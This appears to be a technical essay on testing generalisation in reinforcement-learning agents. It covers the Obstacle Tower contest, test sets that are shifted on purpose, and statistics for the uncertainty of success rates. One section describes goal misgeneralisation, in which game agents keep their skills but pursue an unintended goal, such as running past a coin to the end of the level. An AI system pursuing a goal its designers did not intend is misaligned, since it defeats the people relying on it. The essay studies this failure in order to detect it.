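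According to Unity, more than 350 teams entered the first round, and a team had to average five floors in unseen towers to reach the second. Three quarters of the 44 listed qualifiers averaged between 5.0 and 5.6 floors, so most had got as far as the locked doors and little further. The top entry, by Alex Nichol, averaged 16.4, and PPO Dash came second with 10.0.

PPO Dash had also scored exactly 10.0, with a standard deviation of zero, in the five of the 100 public towers that Booth kept out of early training for validation. The matching scores are weaker evidence of generalisation than they appear, because the block puzzle on floor 10 stopped every attempt at the same place. But the agent finished the first ten floors of every unfamiliar tower, so it had clearly learned to use keys in general.

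For the second round, Unity extended the tower from 25 to 100 floors and added themes, obstacles and enemies to the higher ones. The organisers confirmed, in a forum thread that joe_booth started, that they would again test in five held-out towers. The final averages, as Unity reported them, were:

| Place | Entrant | Average floors | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alex Nichol | 19.4 | Imitation of people, then PPO |
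| 2 | Compscience.org | 16.0 | PPO with fewer actions and extra rewards |
| 3 | Songbin Choi | 13.2 | PPO with a memory and recorded human play |
| 4 | Joe Booth | 10.8 | PPO Dash with human demonstrations |
| 5 | Doug Meng | 10.0 | A modified version of IMPALA |
| 6 | UEFDL | 10.0 | One network for floors 0–4, another for 5–9 |

Every average in both rounds is a multiple of 0.2, except for a discrepancy of 0.001 in the first. One attempt at each of five towers would produce multiples of 0.2, whereas five attempts at each would produce multiples of 0.04. The contest therefore seems to have used fewer episodes than Juliani and colleagues recommended, and an average over five towers is imprecise in any case. Entrants could also submit many times and see their results for each tower, which gave them some chance to pick an agent that had scored well by luck.

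Nichol trained the winning agent in three steps. The first was a classifier, a network that recognises objects such as boxes and doors, which gave the agent a record of what it had seen in the last 50 steps. In the second, the agent learned to copy recordings of people playing. In the third, it practised with PPO. Ordinary PPO adds a bonus for random behaviour so that the agent keeps exploring. Nichol replaced this bonus with a penalty for moving away from the copied policy, so the agent was in effect maximising

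return − β × D(π, π_copy),

where D measures how much its action probabilities differ from those of the copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. An agent pressing buttons at random will almost never push a block all the way to its spot, but one that starts by acting roughly like a person will do so fairly often, and the reward can then improve on that. Pleines and colleagues credit this approach with getting Nichol's agent through the block puzzle. The three entries at the bottom of the table stopped at or just beyond it. Booth (2019), in *I Placed 4th in my First AI Competition*, writes that PPO Dash never fully mastered floor 10.

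The runner-up, a university team, trained its agent for 10 billion steps, but the agent still had trouble with new towers. In a forum thread, *Different results between training, debug and evaluation*, a team member reported an average above 20 floors in the training towers and much lower scores in the official test. The agent got through floor 5 in 99% of attempts at the training towers but never got past it in one of the test towers. The team had not expected the agent to overfit such a complex environment but decided that it probably had. Choi suspected that the third-placed agent had also overfitted, since it had trained in all 100 towers, leaving none for validation.

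The contest used only the weak test. Unity said it left out the strong test because its own agents had done very badly in an unfamiliar theme.

### Did the winner beat people?

Nichol's 19.4 floors and the human average of about 15, which are often compared, come from different versions of Obstacle Tower. The employees played version 1.0, and the final used version 2. Between the two, Unity moved the block puzzle's reset button so that players were less likely to press it by accident. Averaging 15 floors requires solving some of these puzzles, so the employees may have had the harder task.

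Nichol's first-round score of 16.4 floors in unseen towers is the better comparison with the employees' 15.6, since it comes from version 1. With five test towers and a handful of people, that is a tie between an agent trained for a long time on human recordings and people who had practised for five minutes. The lower ceiling of 25 floors doesn't affect the comparison much, because none of the employees got beyond 22.

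Experienced players do far better. *Unity* (2018), a paper about the company's software that its developers later updated with the contest results, gives an average of about 50 floors for experts, which must refer to the 100-floor version. Choi, who had played a lot while recording demonstrations, put human performance at around floor 30. Unity was therefore too generous when it announced that the winner had performed about as well as experienced players, because the winner was better than a beginner but well short of an expert.

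### Familiar towers in unfamiliar colours

Pleines and colleagues, whose original entry had placed seventh in the contest, went back to the strong test in 2020. They trained on 100 towers in three themes (Ancient, Industrial and Modern) and held out two (Moorish and Future). They limited the tower to ten floors, partly because the game runs slowly, so the best possible score was 10. After three training runs, the averages were:

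| Towers | Themes | Average floors |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | 8.7 |
| New | Training | About 6 |
| New | Held out | 1.15 and 0.93 |

The agent climbed nearly three fewer floors in new towers, and new themes reduced its climb by about five more floors. It had trained on three themes, one more than Juliani and colleagues' agents, but this was not enough for it to recognise doors and stairs in a fourth. In the new themes it usually failed before reaching a locked door.

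The two held-out themes might be harder than the others for any agent. The training themes differed in difficulty. In one hard room, where the agent has to make two jumps in a row to reach a key, it succeeded in about a third of attempts in the Industrial and Modern themes but never in Ancient, where everything is a similar brown. Training a second agent on Moorish and Future would have shown whether those themes are harder, but the game's speed limited how many experiments Pleines and colleagues could run. The agent averaged several floors in its weakest training theme, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain its score of about 1 in the held-out themes.

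A programming error may have hurt the agent's performance in new themes. The researchers accidentally scaled the pixel values down twice, which made every image 255 times fainter than they intended. The agent learned well enough from these images in the training themes, but nobody knows whether it would have coped better with new themes if the images had been scaled correctly.

### After the contest

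The highest published score in the contest's test towers appears to be 23.6 floors, from *Integrating Distributed Architectures in Highly Modular RL Libraries* (2020). The agent trained in the usual 100 towers for about 11 days. According to *Unity 3D Obstacle Tower Environment*, part of the documentation for PyTorchRL, the software used, each training episode began on a random floor no higher than the highest one reached in the previous episode. This gave the agent much more practice on the upper floors than always starting from the bottom would have. The agent also earned extra rewards for noticing blocks and for pushing them into place, so it could learn the block puzzle without copying people.

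The 23.6 figure is probably a little too high. The researchers saved the agent at intervals during training, tested the saved versions in the five test towers and reported the best average, which probably owes something to luck. They also report that the agent's scores were consistently above Nichol's 19.4, so it was probably the better agent, though the margin is uncertain.

Researchers still cite Obstacle Tower, for example in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) and *GlyphBench* (2026), but no new scores seem to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The official code was last changed in July 2020, according to *obstacle tower env*, a listing for open-source contributors on Good First Issue. The game's slow speed may be one reason for the lack of interest. On Pleines and colleagues' computer, it ran at 43 steps per second, compared with 5,375 for CoinRun. At that rate, a single copy of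 the game would need almost eight weeks to run the 200 million steps that Booth used.

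## From 2019: Test sets made different from training on purpose

Obstacle Tower's held-out theme was one of several tests from 2019 onwards in which designers deliberately changed something between training and testing. Testing on new layouts from the same generator can show that an agent has memorised its training layouts, but it misses some mistakes however many new layouts researchers use.

Suppose a generator draws a different maze every time but always puts the exit in the north-east corner. One agent has learned to look for the exit door, and another has learned to go to the north-east corner. Both escape from every maze the generator can produce, so they have the same success rate on any number of held-out mazes from this generator. To distinguish them, the test set must include mazes with the exit somewhere else.

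A few exceptions don't help much. If one maze in 100 has its exit in another corner, a held-out set of 64 mazes has only a 47% chance of containing one. The corner-seeking agent would still escape from about 99% of mazes on average, and most researchers would take that for near-perfect performance. To find the mistake, a designer has to guess which pattern the agent might be relying on and build test layouts that break it.

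### Inside or outside the training range

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Robert Kirk and colleagues, gives a framework for describing these choices. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training before the test. Each version of an environment has a context, which is either a seed or a list of settings. The context can affect how an episode starts, how the environment responds to actions, what the agent observes and what earns a reward. In a Doom maze, it could set the wall layout, the speed of the monsters, the textures and the object to collect. The agent's available actions stay the same.

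The framework also describes where the test values lie relative to the training values. Bono (2022), in *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, repeats the survey's example of an agent that trains with varying friction or varying gravity, but never with both away from their normal values. A maze designer could do the same with size and light. The training mazes might be 11 to 21 cells wide in full light, or 11 cells wide with the light anywhere between 50% and 100%. Four test mazes would then relate to training as follows:

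| Test maze | Relation to the training mazes | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cells, full light | Inside the range | Interpolation |
| 15 cells, 70% light | Each value inside its range, but never in this combination | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 27 cells, full light | Size outside its range | Extrapolation in one factor |
| 27 cells, 30% light | Both values outside their ranges | Extrapolation in both factors |

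This works only for settings that have an order. A brick texture isn't between two other textures, so it is either familiar or new. The designer also needs more control than a seed allows, which is one reason Kirk and colleagues argue against benchmarks that rely on procedural generation alone. A more drastic change is to test the agent in layouts from another generator, as researchers later did with houses.

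### Thirteen memory tasks

*Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) describes a suite of 13 tasks built at DeepMind with tests of interpolation and extrapolation. Four take place in a simulated psychology laboratory, where the agent looks at images on a screen and, for example, indicates whether it has seen one before. In another four, the agent walks from one room to a nearly identical one and has to spot the difference. Four more are navigation tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal repeatedly. In the last, it has to work out the order of a series of objects from pairs of neighbouring objects.

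Each task has a small and a large version for training, and the environment picks one at random. It also has two held-out levels, one medium and one extra large. Depending on the task, size means the number of objects, the length of a delay, the width of the arena or something else that makes the task demand more memory. The held-out levels also change what the agent sees or where it has to go. For instance, an agent that trained with the digits 0 to 4 has to remember 5 to 9.

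The labels don't always fit. In two of the image tasks, both training versions have 50 trials per episode, but the "interpolation" level has 40, which is outside the training range, though on the easier side.

Faulkner and colleagues started from the IMPALA agent with a recurrent memory. They added a store of past moments that the agent can search for those most like the present one. The store empties at the end of each episode. During training, the agent also learned to predict what it would observe next. Averaged over the suite, this Memory Recall Agent had a human-normalised score of 92.9 in training, 56.2 on the medium levels and 52.6 on the extra-large ones. The plain IMPALA agent scored 73.0, 40.2 and 35.6.

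For both agents, nearly all of the drop came between training and the medium level, where the size was mostly within the training range. Going beyond that range lowered scores by only about four more points. The changed objects and places may therefore have lowered scores more than the change in size did, and one of the navigation tasks gives stronger evidence of this.

### A maze with its goal in the other half

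The task is a modified version of a DeepMind Lab "explore" level with a generated maze. The agent has two minutes to reach a visible goal as often as it can, and it restarts at a random place each time. The training mazes measured 11×11 or 21×21, with the goal somewhere in the northern half. The held-out mazes measured 15×15 and 27×27, with the goal in the southern half. These are the average returns:

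| Player | Training mazes | 15×15, held out | 27×27, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory | 174.6 | 43.6 | 11.9 |
| Agent with recurrent memory (IMPALA) | 463.4 | 27.1 | 6.5 |
| Memory Recall Agent | 546.1 | 40.6 | 14.2 |
| The same, but trained to reconstruct images instead of predicting | 655.1 | 49.5 | 57.2 |
| Humans | 364.0 in small mazes, 104.0 in large | 198.0 | 86.0 |
| Random actions | 7.8 in small mazes, 2.0 in large | 3.9 | 1.2 |

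A person who played small and large mazes equally often would average 234, less than half the Memory Recall Agent's training score. In the 15×15 mazes, the agent scored about a fifth as much as people did. Its human-normalised score was 19 there and 15 in the largest mazes.

The position of the goal is the most likely explanation for the fall at 15×15. An agent that had always found the goal in the north could have learned to search there first, if it could tell directions apart, perhaps from the sky. Maze size can't explain the fall, because humans and random play both scored between their small-maze and large-maze results at 15×15, as expected for a medium-sized maze. Unfamiliar walls are also an unlikely cause, since the original "explore" task draws a new maze for every episode.

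Memory seems to have helped little once the goal moved. In training, the IMPALA agent collected more than two and a half times as much as the agent without memory, but it collected less than that agent on both held-out levels. Perhaps it had learned a more efficient search of the half where the goal had been in training.

Faulkner and colleagues did not test the agents in 11×11 mazes with a southern goal or in 15×15 mazes with a northern one, because they thought the results would lack a clear interpretation. Those tests would have helped to settle the matter, though. They are the most useful combinations for finding the cause of a failure because each changes only one thing.

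The researchers picked the best stretch of each training run and took the held-out scores from the same point, which slightly inflates the training scores, but not enough to explain a fall of more than 90%. They also trained each agent only three times. The last agent in the table scored 49.5 and 57.2, with standard errors of about 24 points, so there is no good evidence that it did better in the larger mazes.

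Changing the goal's location didn't hurt every agent this badly. In one arena with fixed buildings and a visible goal, the image-reconstructing agent was tested with goals in quadrants where it had never found one. It scored 25.2 on the medium level and 12.5 on the extra-large one, close to the human scores of 23.5 and 14.3. When the goal was invisible, it scored only 2.8 and 1.2, compared with 12.4 and 4.9 for humans. A visible goal probably lets an agent recover from searching the wrong area first.

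### New walls in a familiar maze

In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) changed only the appearance of a DeepMind Lab maze between training and testing. They trained each agent in one fixed layout with one wall style and one floor style, then tested it in the same layout with new styles. The agent had 90 seconds to collect goal objects worth 10 points each. They repeated this with ten layouts and used 36 combinations of wall and floor styles that no agent had seen.

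An agent trained with PPO, the algorithm many Obstacle Tower entrants used, scored about 350 in its training style and 55 in the new ones. The walls hadn't moved, so the agent can't have failed because it didn't know a route. Lee and colleagues note that the mazes were small enough for an agent to do well just by moving around and recognising the goal, so in the new styles this agent apparently couldn't do even that.

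Training in 16 combinations of styles instead of one raised the score in new styles to 218. The researchers' method scored 358 with only one training style. It passes the image through a small network with random weights before the agent sees it, and draws new weights at every training iteration. This scrambles colours and textures but leaves most shapes recognisable, so the agent must learn to rely on them. On average, the agent gets the original image in one iteration out of ten.

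The differences are large, but so is the variation, with a standard deviation of 99 points for the agent trained in 16 combinations and 82 for the new method. Every agent already knew its layout, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of them would do in a new maze with new walls.

Lee and colleagues tested whether their method, which discards colour, would fail where colour matters. They made a version of CoinRun, the 2D jumping game, with good gold coins and bad silver ones. Their agent still did well against new backgrounds. They attribute this to other cues it could use, such as the coins' positions, since the layout never changed. If so, the agent had learned to visit certain places rather than to collect gold, and it would have gone to the silver coins if the two kinds had been swapped. The test couldn't reveal this because it changed only the background.

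### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran tests that do reveal it, also in 2D games. They trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and then put the coin in other places. The agents still jumped over the obstacles competently, but they often went past the coin to the end of the level. In a maze game, the researchers trained agents with a piece of cheese always in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents tended to go to the corner anyway.

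Goal misgeneralisation is this combination of intact skills and a wrong goal. It differs from the failure in Lee and colleagues' mazes, where PPO agents no longer collected much. An agent that runs past the coin and an agent that falls into the first pit both score 0, so researchers can't distinguish these failures by success rate alone and also have to record where the agent went. If it reliably reaches the place where the coin used to be, it can still navigate.

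Throughout training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned exactly the same rewards, so the rewards didn't favour the goal the designers intended. Testing on new levels that also have the coin at the end can't show which goal the agent has learned. Cobbe and colleagues' best agents scored highly on new CoinRun levels, which is good evidence that they had learned to cross unfamiliar levels, but they would have scored the same whether they were looking for coins or simply running to the right.

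The remedy is to break the coincidence during training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents ignored the coin much less often if even a small share of the training levels had it in a random place. But a designer has to think of the coincidence first, and a generator's rules can create many that nobody intended, such as an exit that is always far from the start or a key that is always in a dead end.

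The southern goals in DeepMind's maze might be a 3D example. The agents' returns alone aren't enough to show this, since they would be equally low whether the agents had confidently searched the northern half or wandered at random.

### Counting the changes in LevDoom

*LevDoom* (Tomilin, Dai and colleagues, 2022) groups its shifted tests into difficulty levels based on how many things change at once. The benchmark has four ViZDoom scenarios, in which the agent has to shoot approaching monsters, collect health kits, hunt enemies or dodge projectiles. Hunting is scored by kills, and the other three by how long the agent stays alive, up to 2,100 frames.

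The benchmark's software page, *LevDoom*, lists the possible changes, which include new textures, extra obstacles, a different viewing height, and enemies or items of another size, type, appearance or speed. Level 0 is the original scenario, and each later level combines more changes. In the first scenario, for example, level 2 has stone walls and flying enemies, while level 3 has mossy bricks and flying enemies of a different size.

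According to *Reinforcement Learning Module*, the instructions for repeating the experiments, the agents trained on levels 0 and 1 together and were tested on levels 2, 3 and 4. PPO, DQN and Rainbow, which builds on the older DQN, were each trained five times. Tomilin and colleagues report that popular algorithms failed in the modified environments and that the levels became progressively harder for them.

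A test measures combinatorial interpolation when it combines changes that the agent saw one at a time in level 1. If the test includes a change that was absent from training, it also measures how the agent handles something new. A single score for a level can cover both kinds of test.

Counting changes measures difficulty only roughly. New textures alter only what the agent sees, whereas faster enemies and extra obstacles, like larger mazes, make the task harder for any player. Training another agent directly on level 3 and comparing the two agents' scores can help distinguish poor generalisation from a harder game. Lee and colleagues included such an agent to estimate the best achievable score.

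Survival times also need a lower baseline, because even an agent that stands still survives for a while, as in ViZDoom's acid-floor maze.

### One change at a time

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, object that benchmarks such as LevDoom and Obstacle Tower vary many factors together, so nobody can tell which one caused a failure. Their benchmark is a 2D game in which a character runs and jumps to the right. It has 34 pairs of training and test settings. The settings in each pair differ in only one visual respect and have the same obstacles, controls and rewards.

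This makes it possible to say exactly what a fall in the score means. Let s be the actual situation in the game, o the image that the agent receives and a its action. For an agent without memory, the probability of an action in a given situation is

π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) × O_ξ(o | s),

where π is the trained policy and O_ξ gives the probability of each image under the visual settings ξ. New colours change O_ξ and nothing else. Any difference in score therefore comes from the agent acting differently in the same situations, and it can't come from the game having become harder to play.

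Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard PPO agent ten times on each pair. It succeeded if it covered nearly the whole course. The average success rates were:

| What changed | Training appearance | Test appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, such as brightness, hue or noise | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the level's structures | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
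| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% |
| Appearance of the agent's own character | 76% | 60% |

A policy that always holds down "right" and "jump" succeeds 59% of the time without looking at the screen. In five of the six groups, the trained agents succeeded less often than this blind policy. The blind policy has a far lower return because the game penalises jumping, which is a good reason to report both success rate and return.

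With the filters on, the agents' success rate fell by more than 80%, but they still covered almost 90% of their usual distance, so they could evidently get most of the way but not finish. Average distance alone would have made the filters look fairly harmless.

Because only one thing changes, the pairs also show what kind of training helps. Agents that trained on a black background lost 99% of their success when the background became purple, lime or indigo. Agents that trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% with the same new colours. Agents that trained with three background pictures did as well with an unfamiliar picture as with the ones they had trained with.

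The test figures are somewhat optimistic. The researchers wanted to know how well an agent could do at its best, so they evaluated each agent repeatedly during training and kept its best result in each setting, including the test setting.

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) varies the structure of a maze in a similar way. Its Endless T-Maze is a chain of corridors, each of which starts with a signal to turn left or right at the next junction. The agent has to forget the previous signal and remember the new one. The maze isn't 3D, and the agent receives a few numbers instead of an image, so poor vision can't cause its failures.

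The researchers could change the number of corridors while keeping their length the same, or the other way round. An agent with an ordinary recurrent memory, trained in corridors of random length up to 5, handled every number of corridors tested and had some success with lengths up to 10. An agent with a newer kind of memory, Fast and Forgetful Memory, also handled more corridors than in training, but only when they were all the same length. A single test with longer, more numerous and more varied corridors would have shown that the second agent failed, but not that irregular lengths were the problem.

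"Interpolation" can describe quite different tests in different papers. Shchendrigin and colleagues use it for any test with fewer or shorter corridors than in training. In Kirk and colleagues' framework, a test with three corridors is outside the training range of an agent that trained only on chains of ten.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss failures that occur only when factors are combined. An agent might cope with dim light and with a larger maze but fail in a large, dim maze. Ten factors make 45 possible pairs, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A reasonable compromise is to test factors one at a time to find causes, then test a few of the combinations most likely to occur in use.

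### Are these tests fair?

Bono objects that the usual tests favour humans, because researchers choose test environments that a human designer judges to be similar to the training ones, and nobody can measure how different two environments are. A change of wallpaper seems trivial to people, who have seen thousands of rooms, but it can alter every number that a neural network receives.

Bono added noise to the 2D game Pac-Man, so that moves didn't always have their normal result, and humans then did worse than the learning algorithms. The thesis describes the findings as preliminary, and one game can't establish how people and machines compare in general. But it does show that the kind of change made to a game can determine which of them does better.

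The designers' choice also affects the size of the reported gaps. Cherepanov and colleagues selected their 34 pairs after a trial run with the same kind of agent they later tested, looking for a range that included severe failures. They present the pairs as a reference set rather than a ranking of difficulty. The averages in the table therefore don't estimate how much a typical visual change would hurt an agent.

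DeepMind's maze raises a different question of fairness. If the goal is always in the north during training, the agent should learn to search there first, but a test with southern goals penalises it for doing so. The human players had about five attempts at each level, far too few to form such a habit. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of a bad learning algorithm, since any algorithm that made good use of its training might have scored low too.

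They are still good evidence about the trained agent. Someone who wants to use it in places where the goal could be anywhere needs to know that it may fail, whoever is to blame. The same reply answers much of Bono's objection. A household robot will encounter unfamiliar wallpaper whether or not anyone can measure how unfamiliar it is, so the test is worth running even if it is easier for people. There is much less reason to test a change that would never occur in the agent's intended use.

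Bono proposes increasing the size of a change step by step and plotting the score at each step. This shows where an agent starts to fail and depends less on a single arbitrary test. Surprisingly, in the Pac-Man experiments, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy versions than agents trained in them. If that holds elsewhere, an agent trained directly in the test conditions, which Lee and colleagues used as their upper bound, isn't always the best an algorithm can do.

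## From 2021: How certain a measured success rate is

Researchers usually want to know how often an agent would succeed across all the layouts a generator can produce, but they can test it on only some of them. A different draw of layouts would give a somewhat different success rate, as would an agent from another training run. A second round of attempts at the same layouts might also give a somewhat different rate, since many agents choose their actions partly at random.

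Suppose researchers train R agents in separate runs and test each one m times in each of the same L layouts. The variance of the average score is roughly

V_run / R + V_layout / L + V_episode / (R × L × m),

where V_run reflects how much the trained agents differ in ability, V_layout how much the layouts differ in difficulty, and V_episode how much repeated attempts at one layout differ. (This ignores the possibility that some agents suit particular layouts.) Extra episodes reduce only the last term, so a test with thousands of episodes can still be imprecise if it has few layouts or only one training run.

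### One attempt at each of 64 mazes

Take a single agent that attempts 64 held-out mazes, as many as in Labyrinth's test set, once each and has a success rate of 80%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.80, n = 64 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 69% to 88%. If researchers repeated the test many times with newly drawn mazes and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

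The simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) gives a similar interval here, 70% to 90%, but it is unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. For an agent that escapes from all 64 mazes, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail. Wilson's interval for the same result is 94% to 100%.

The difference between two success rates is less certain than either rate. If two agents with success rates near 80% each attempt a separate set of 64 mazes, the difference between them has a margin of about 14 points either way. The generalisation gap is also a difference between two rates, and in Labyrinth at 11×11 it was about five points. For one agent making one attempt at each maze, the interval would run from roughly −3 to 13 points. Beeching and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but 64 held-out mazes are too few to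 measure a gap of that size well.

Many robotics benchmarks use fewer attempts per task. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, tested robot-arm policies on 120 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl in a bin, with ten episodes per task. They give these approximate margins for the success rate on one task:

| Episodes | Success near 50% | Success near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 points | ±19 points |
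| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |

The margin of 19 points can't be taken literally, since adding it to a 90% success rate gives more than 100%. Wilson's interval for nine successes in ten episodes is 60% to 98%. Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 episodes for drawing conclusions about a single task or comparing policies that differ by less than 10 points. They base their own comparisons on averages over many tasks.

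### Ten attempts at the same maze

Researchers with only 64 mazes can run the agent ten times in each and collect 640 episodes. But an agent that fails in a maze once is likely to fail there again, so the later attempts add less information than new mazes would. The standard correction divides the number of episodes by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of episodes per layout and ρ is the correlation between two episodes in the same layout. If ρ is 0, every episode counts in full. If it is 1, the agent always does the same thing in the same maze and the repeats add nothing.

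For example, suppose an agent always escapes from 60% of a generator's mazes and escapes half the time from the other 40%. Its overall success rate is 80%, and ρ works out to 0.375. With ten episodes per maze, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.375, or about 4.4, so 640 episodes are worth 146 independent ones:

| Test | Episodes | Equivalent independent episodes | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
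| 64 mazes, one attempt each | 64 | 64 | 69% to 88% |
| 64 mazes, ten attempts each | 640 | 146 | 73% to 86% |
| 640 mazes, one attempt each | 640 | 640 | 77% to 83% |

Even with unlimited attempts at each maze, 64 mazes would give no more information than 64 / 0.375, or about 171, independent episodes. A generator can produce new mazes with almost no effort, so there is little reason to repeat old ones, except to find out which mazes an agent fails in consistently.

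Scanned buildings are harder to obtain, and test sets built from them often have many episodes in few buildings. In *AlphaNav*, Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow written directions through such buildings and tested it in 1,839 episodes across 11 buildings. One trained agent succeeded in 53.6% of the episodes. If the episodes were independent, the margin would be 2.3 points. Karim and colleagues instead calculated the interval from the variation between buildings and got 47.7% to 58.7%, a margin of 5.5 points.

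About 316 independent episodes would give the same margin. Solving the formula for ρ gives only about 0.03, so two episodes in the same building were barely more alike than two in different buildings. But with 167 episodes per building, even this weak correlation makes the effective sample size much smaller than the number of episodes.

The correction is unnecessary if the tested layouts are the only ones of interest. A factory that will use a robot for 120 particular tasks needs enough episodes of each, but doesn't have to account for how the benchmark's designers chose the tasks. A maze test almost always needs the correction, because its purpose is to estimate success on mazes in general, not just on the 64 tested.

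### Five towers

Obstacle Tower asked for five attempts at each of five held-out towers. The same correction applies to an average number of floors. If ρ is 0.5, which is only a guess, the 25 attempts give as much information as about eight independent ones, and more attempts at the same five towers could not raise that above ten.

With so few towers, one bad result can dominate. Take an invented agent that climbs 20 floors in four of the towers and gets stuck on floor 5 in the other. Its average is 17, and the usual small-sample formula gives

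17 ± 2.78 × 6.7 / √5,

where 6.7 is the standard deviation between towers. The interval runs from about 9 to 25 floors. The test also gives little idea of how common such bad towers are, since Wilson's interval for one in five is 4% to 62%.

The contest's runner-up had a similar problem, with an agent that never got past floor 5 in one of the test towers. It finished an average of 3.4 floors behind Alex Nichol's agent, or 17 floors in total over five towers. If the runner-up's final submission was still getting stuck in that tower, it alone could account for most of the difference.

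### Three training runs or a hundred

Training runs take the most computation to repeat, because each one trains an agent from scratch. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, report that researchers usually do three to ten. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, a standard set of 2D video games, to see how far results from so few runs can be trusted.

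At least one published ranking looked doubtful afterwards. Two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, adapt Rainbow, the method that Juliani and colleagues used in Obstacle Tower, to learn from a small amount of play. OTR had the better published score, but the larger experiment suggested that DER might be better.

Researchers often summarised such results by the median score across games, which Agarwal and colleagues found could take 50 to 100 runs to estimate well. They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which is the average of the pooled scores from all runs on all games after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. With the invented scores 5, 20, 30, 50, 60, 90, 100 and 400, the ordinary mean is 94, mostly because of the 400. The interquartile mean is the average of 30, 50, 60 and 90, or 57.5, and would stay the same if the top score were 800.

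The interquartile mean works badly for individual episodes that count only as success or failure. If an agent succeeds in 80% of its episodes, all the failures fall in the lowest quarter, and the interquartile mean is 100%. Researchers can apply it to the average scores of whole training runs, but for a single maze task the ordinary success rate is usually more useful, because they also want to know about the mazes in which an agent always fails.

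Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting a bootstrapped interval. A computer draws a new set of runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In their stratified version, it draws separately for each game, so every game keeps its original number of runs. Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, present this work to a wider audience and warn that the prevailing standards might give a false sense of fast progress.

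Agarwal and colleagues note that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow. For example, the three training runs in AlphaNav had success rates of 51.8%, 53.6% and 54.5%. For a single task, a simple bootstrap of three runs gives an interval from the worst run to the best, here 51.8% to 54.5%, because it draws the same run three times often enough to set the limits. The small-sample formula used for the five towers gives about 50% to 57%. This wider interval still covers only the chance involved in training, because all three agents attempted the same episodes in the same 11 buildings.

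Differences between training runs can also be the larger source of uncertainty. Harries and colleagues trained three agents on one fixed map with nine keys to collect. The standard deviation across the three agents was 2.59 keys, which gives their average a 95% margin of error of 6.4 keys in either direction.

### Two agents in the same places

Researchers can compare two agents more precisely by testing both in the same layouts. A hard maze then lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them.

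Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VTM-Nav*, did this with an agent that searches scanned buildings for objects and remembers each building from one episode to the next. In 1,000 episodes it succeeded 72.0% of the time. A comparison agent whose memory they wiped before every episode succeeded 70.0% of the time. The outcomes overlapped as follows:

| | Wiped memory: success | Wiped memory: failure |
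|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory: success | 608 | 112 |
| Lasting memory: failure | 92 | 188 |

The agents' outcomes differed in 204 episodes, and the agent with lasting memory won 112 of them. A fair coin tossed 204 times would give a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck.

The coin comparison treats the episodes as independent, which is especially doubtful here because what the agent remembers from one episode affects the next. Xu and colleagues therefore bootstrapped whole buildings. They drew 36 buildings at random from the 36 in the test, allowing repeats, and kept each building's episodes together, with both agents' results. They recalculated the difference for each of 10,000 such draws. The 95% interval for the two-point gain ran from −0.60 to 3.87 points. Since this includes zero, they treat the gain in success rate as unresolved.

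The same method gave clearer results for two other comparisons. SPL rose from 0.300 to 0.315, with an interval for the gain of 0.003 to 0.027, so the lasting memory probably made the agent more efficient. Its success rate was also 5.5 points higher than that of an agent that kept written notes, with an interval of 0.50 to 7.65.

A small difference can be statistically clear even when both success rates are uncertain. Karim and colleagues compared two ways of collecting extra training data from the agent's own mistakes. Success was 47.1% with one and 49.3% with the other. The paired interval for the gain was 0.7 to 3.7 points, much narrower than the interval for any of their agents alone.

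But they trained an agent only once with the first method. The final success rates of their three main training runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the difference between two unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of about 2 points from luck alone. The two agents here shared their initial training, so luck probably mattered less, but the interval doesn't account for it. A few more training runs would have been more informative than more buildings.

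A small spread between repeated runs can also mislead, by making a result look more certain than it is. In *NavHarness*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on a pretrained model on 2,669 navigation tasks and repeated the whole test three times. Removing a check on the agent's records after each task lowered its success rate from 81.5% to 79.0%. The standard deviations across repeats were only 0.7 and 0.6 points, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from 0.6 to 4.5 points.

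### Choosing the best version

Researchers save the network at intervals during training, so one run produces many possible agents. If they test every saved version on the held-out mazes and report the best score, they are partly selecting for luck.

Suppose ten saved versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and each attempts its own 64 mazes. The standard error of each score is 5 points, and the highest of the ten scores averages about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate. The researchers would therefore report about 88% for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. The excess is smaller if all ten versions attempt the same mazes, since a hard maze lowers all their scores.

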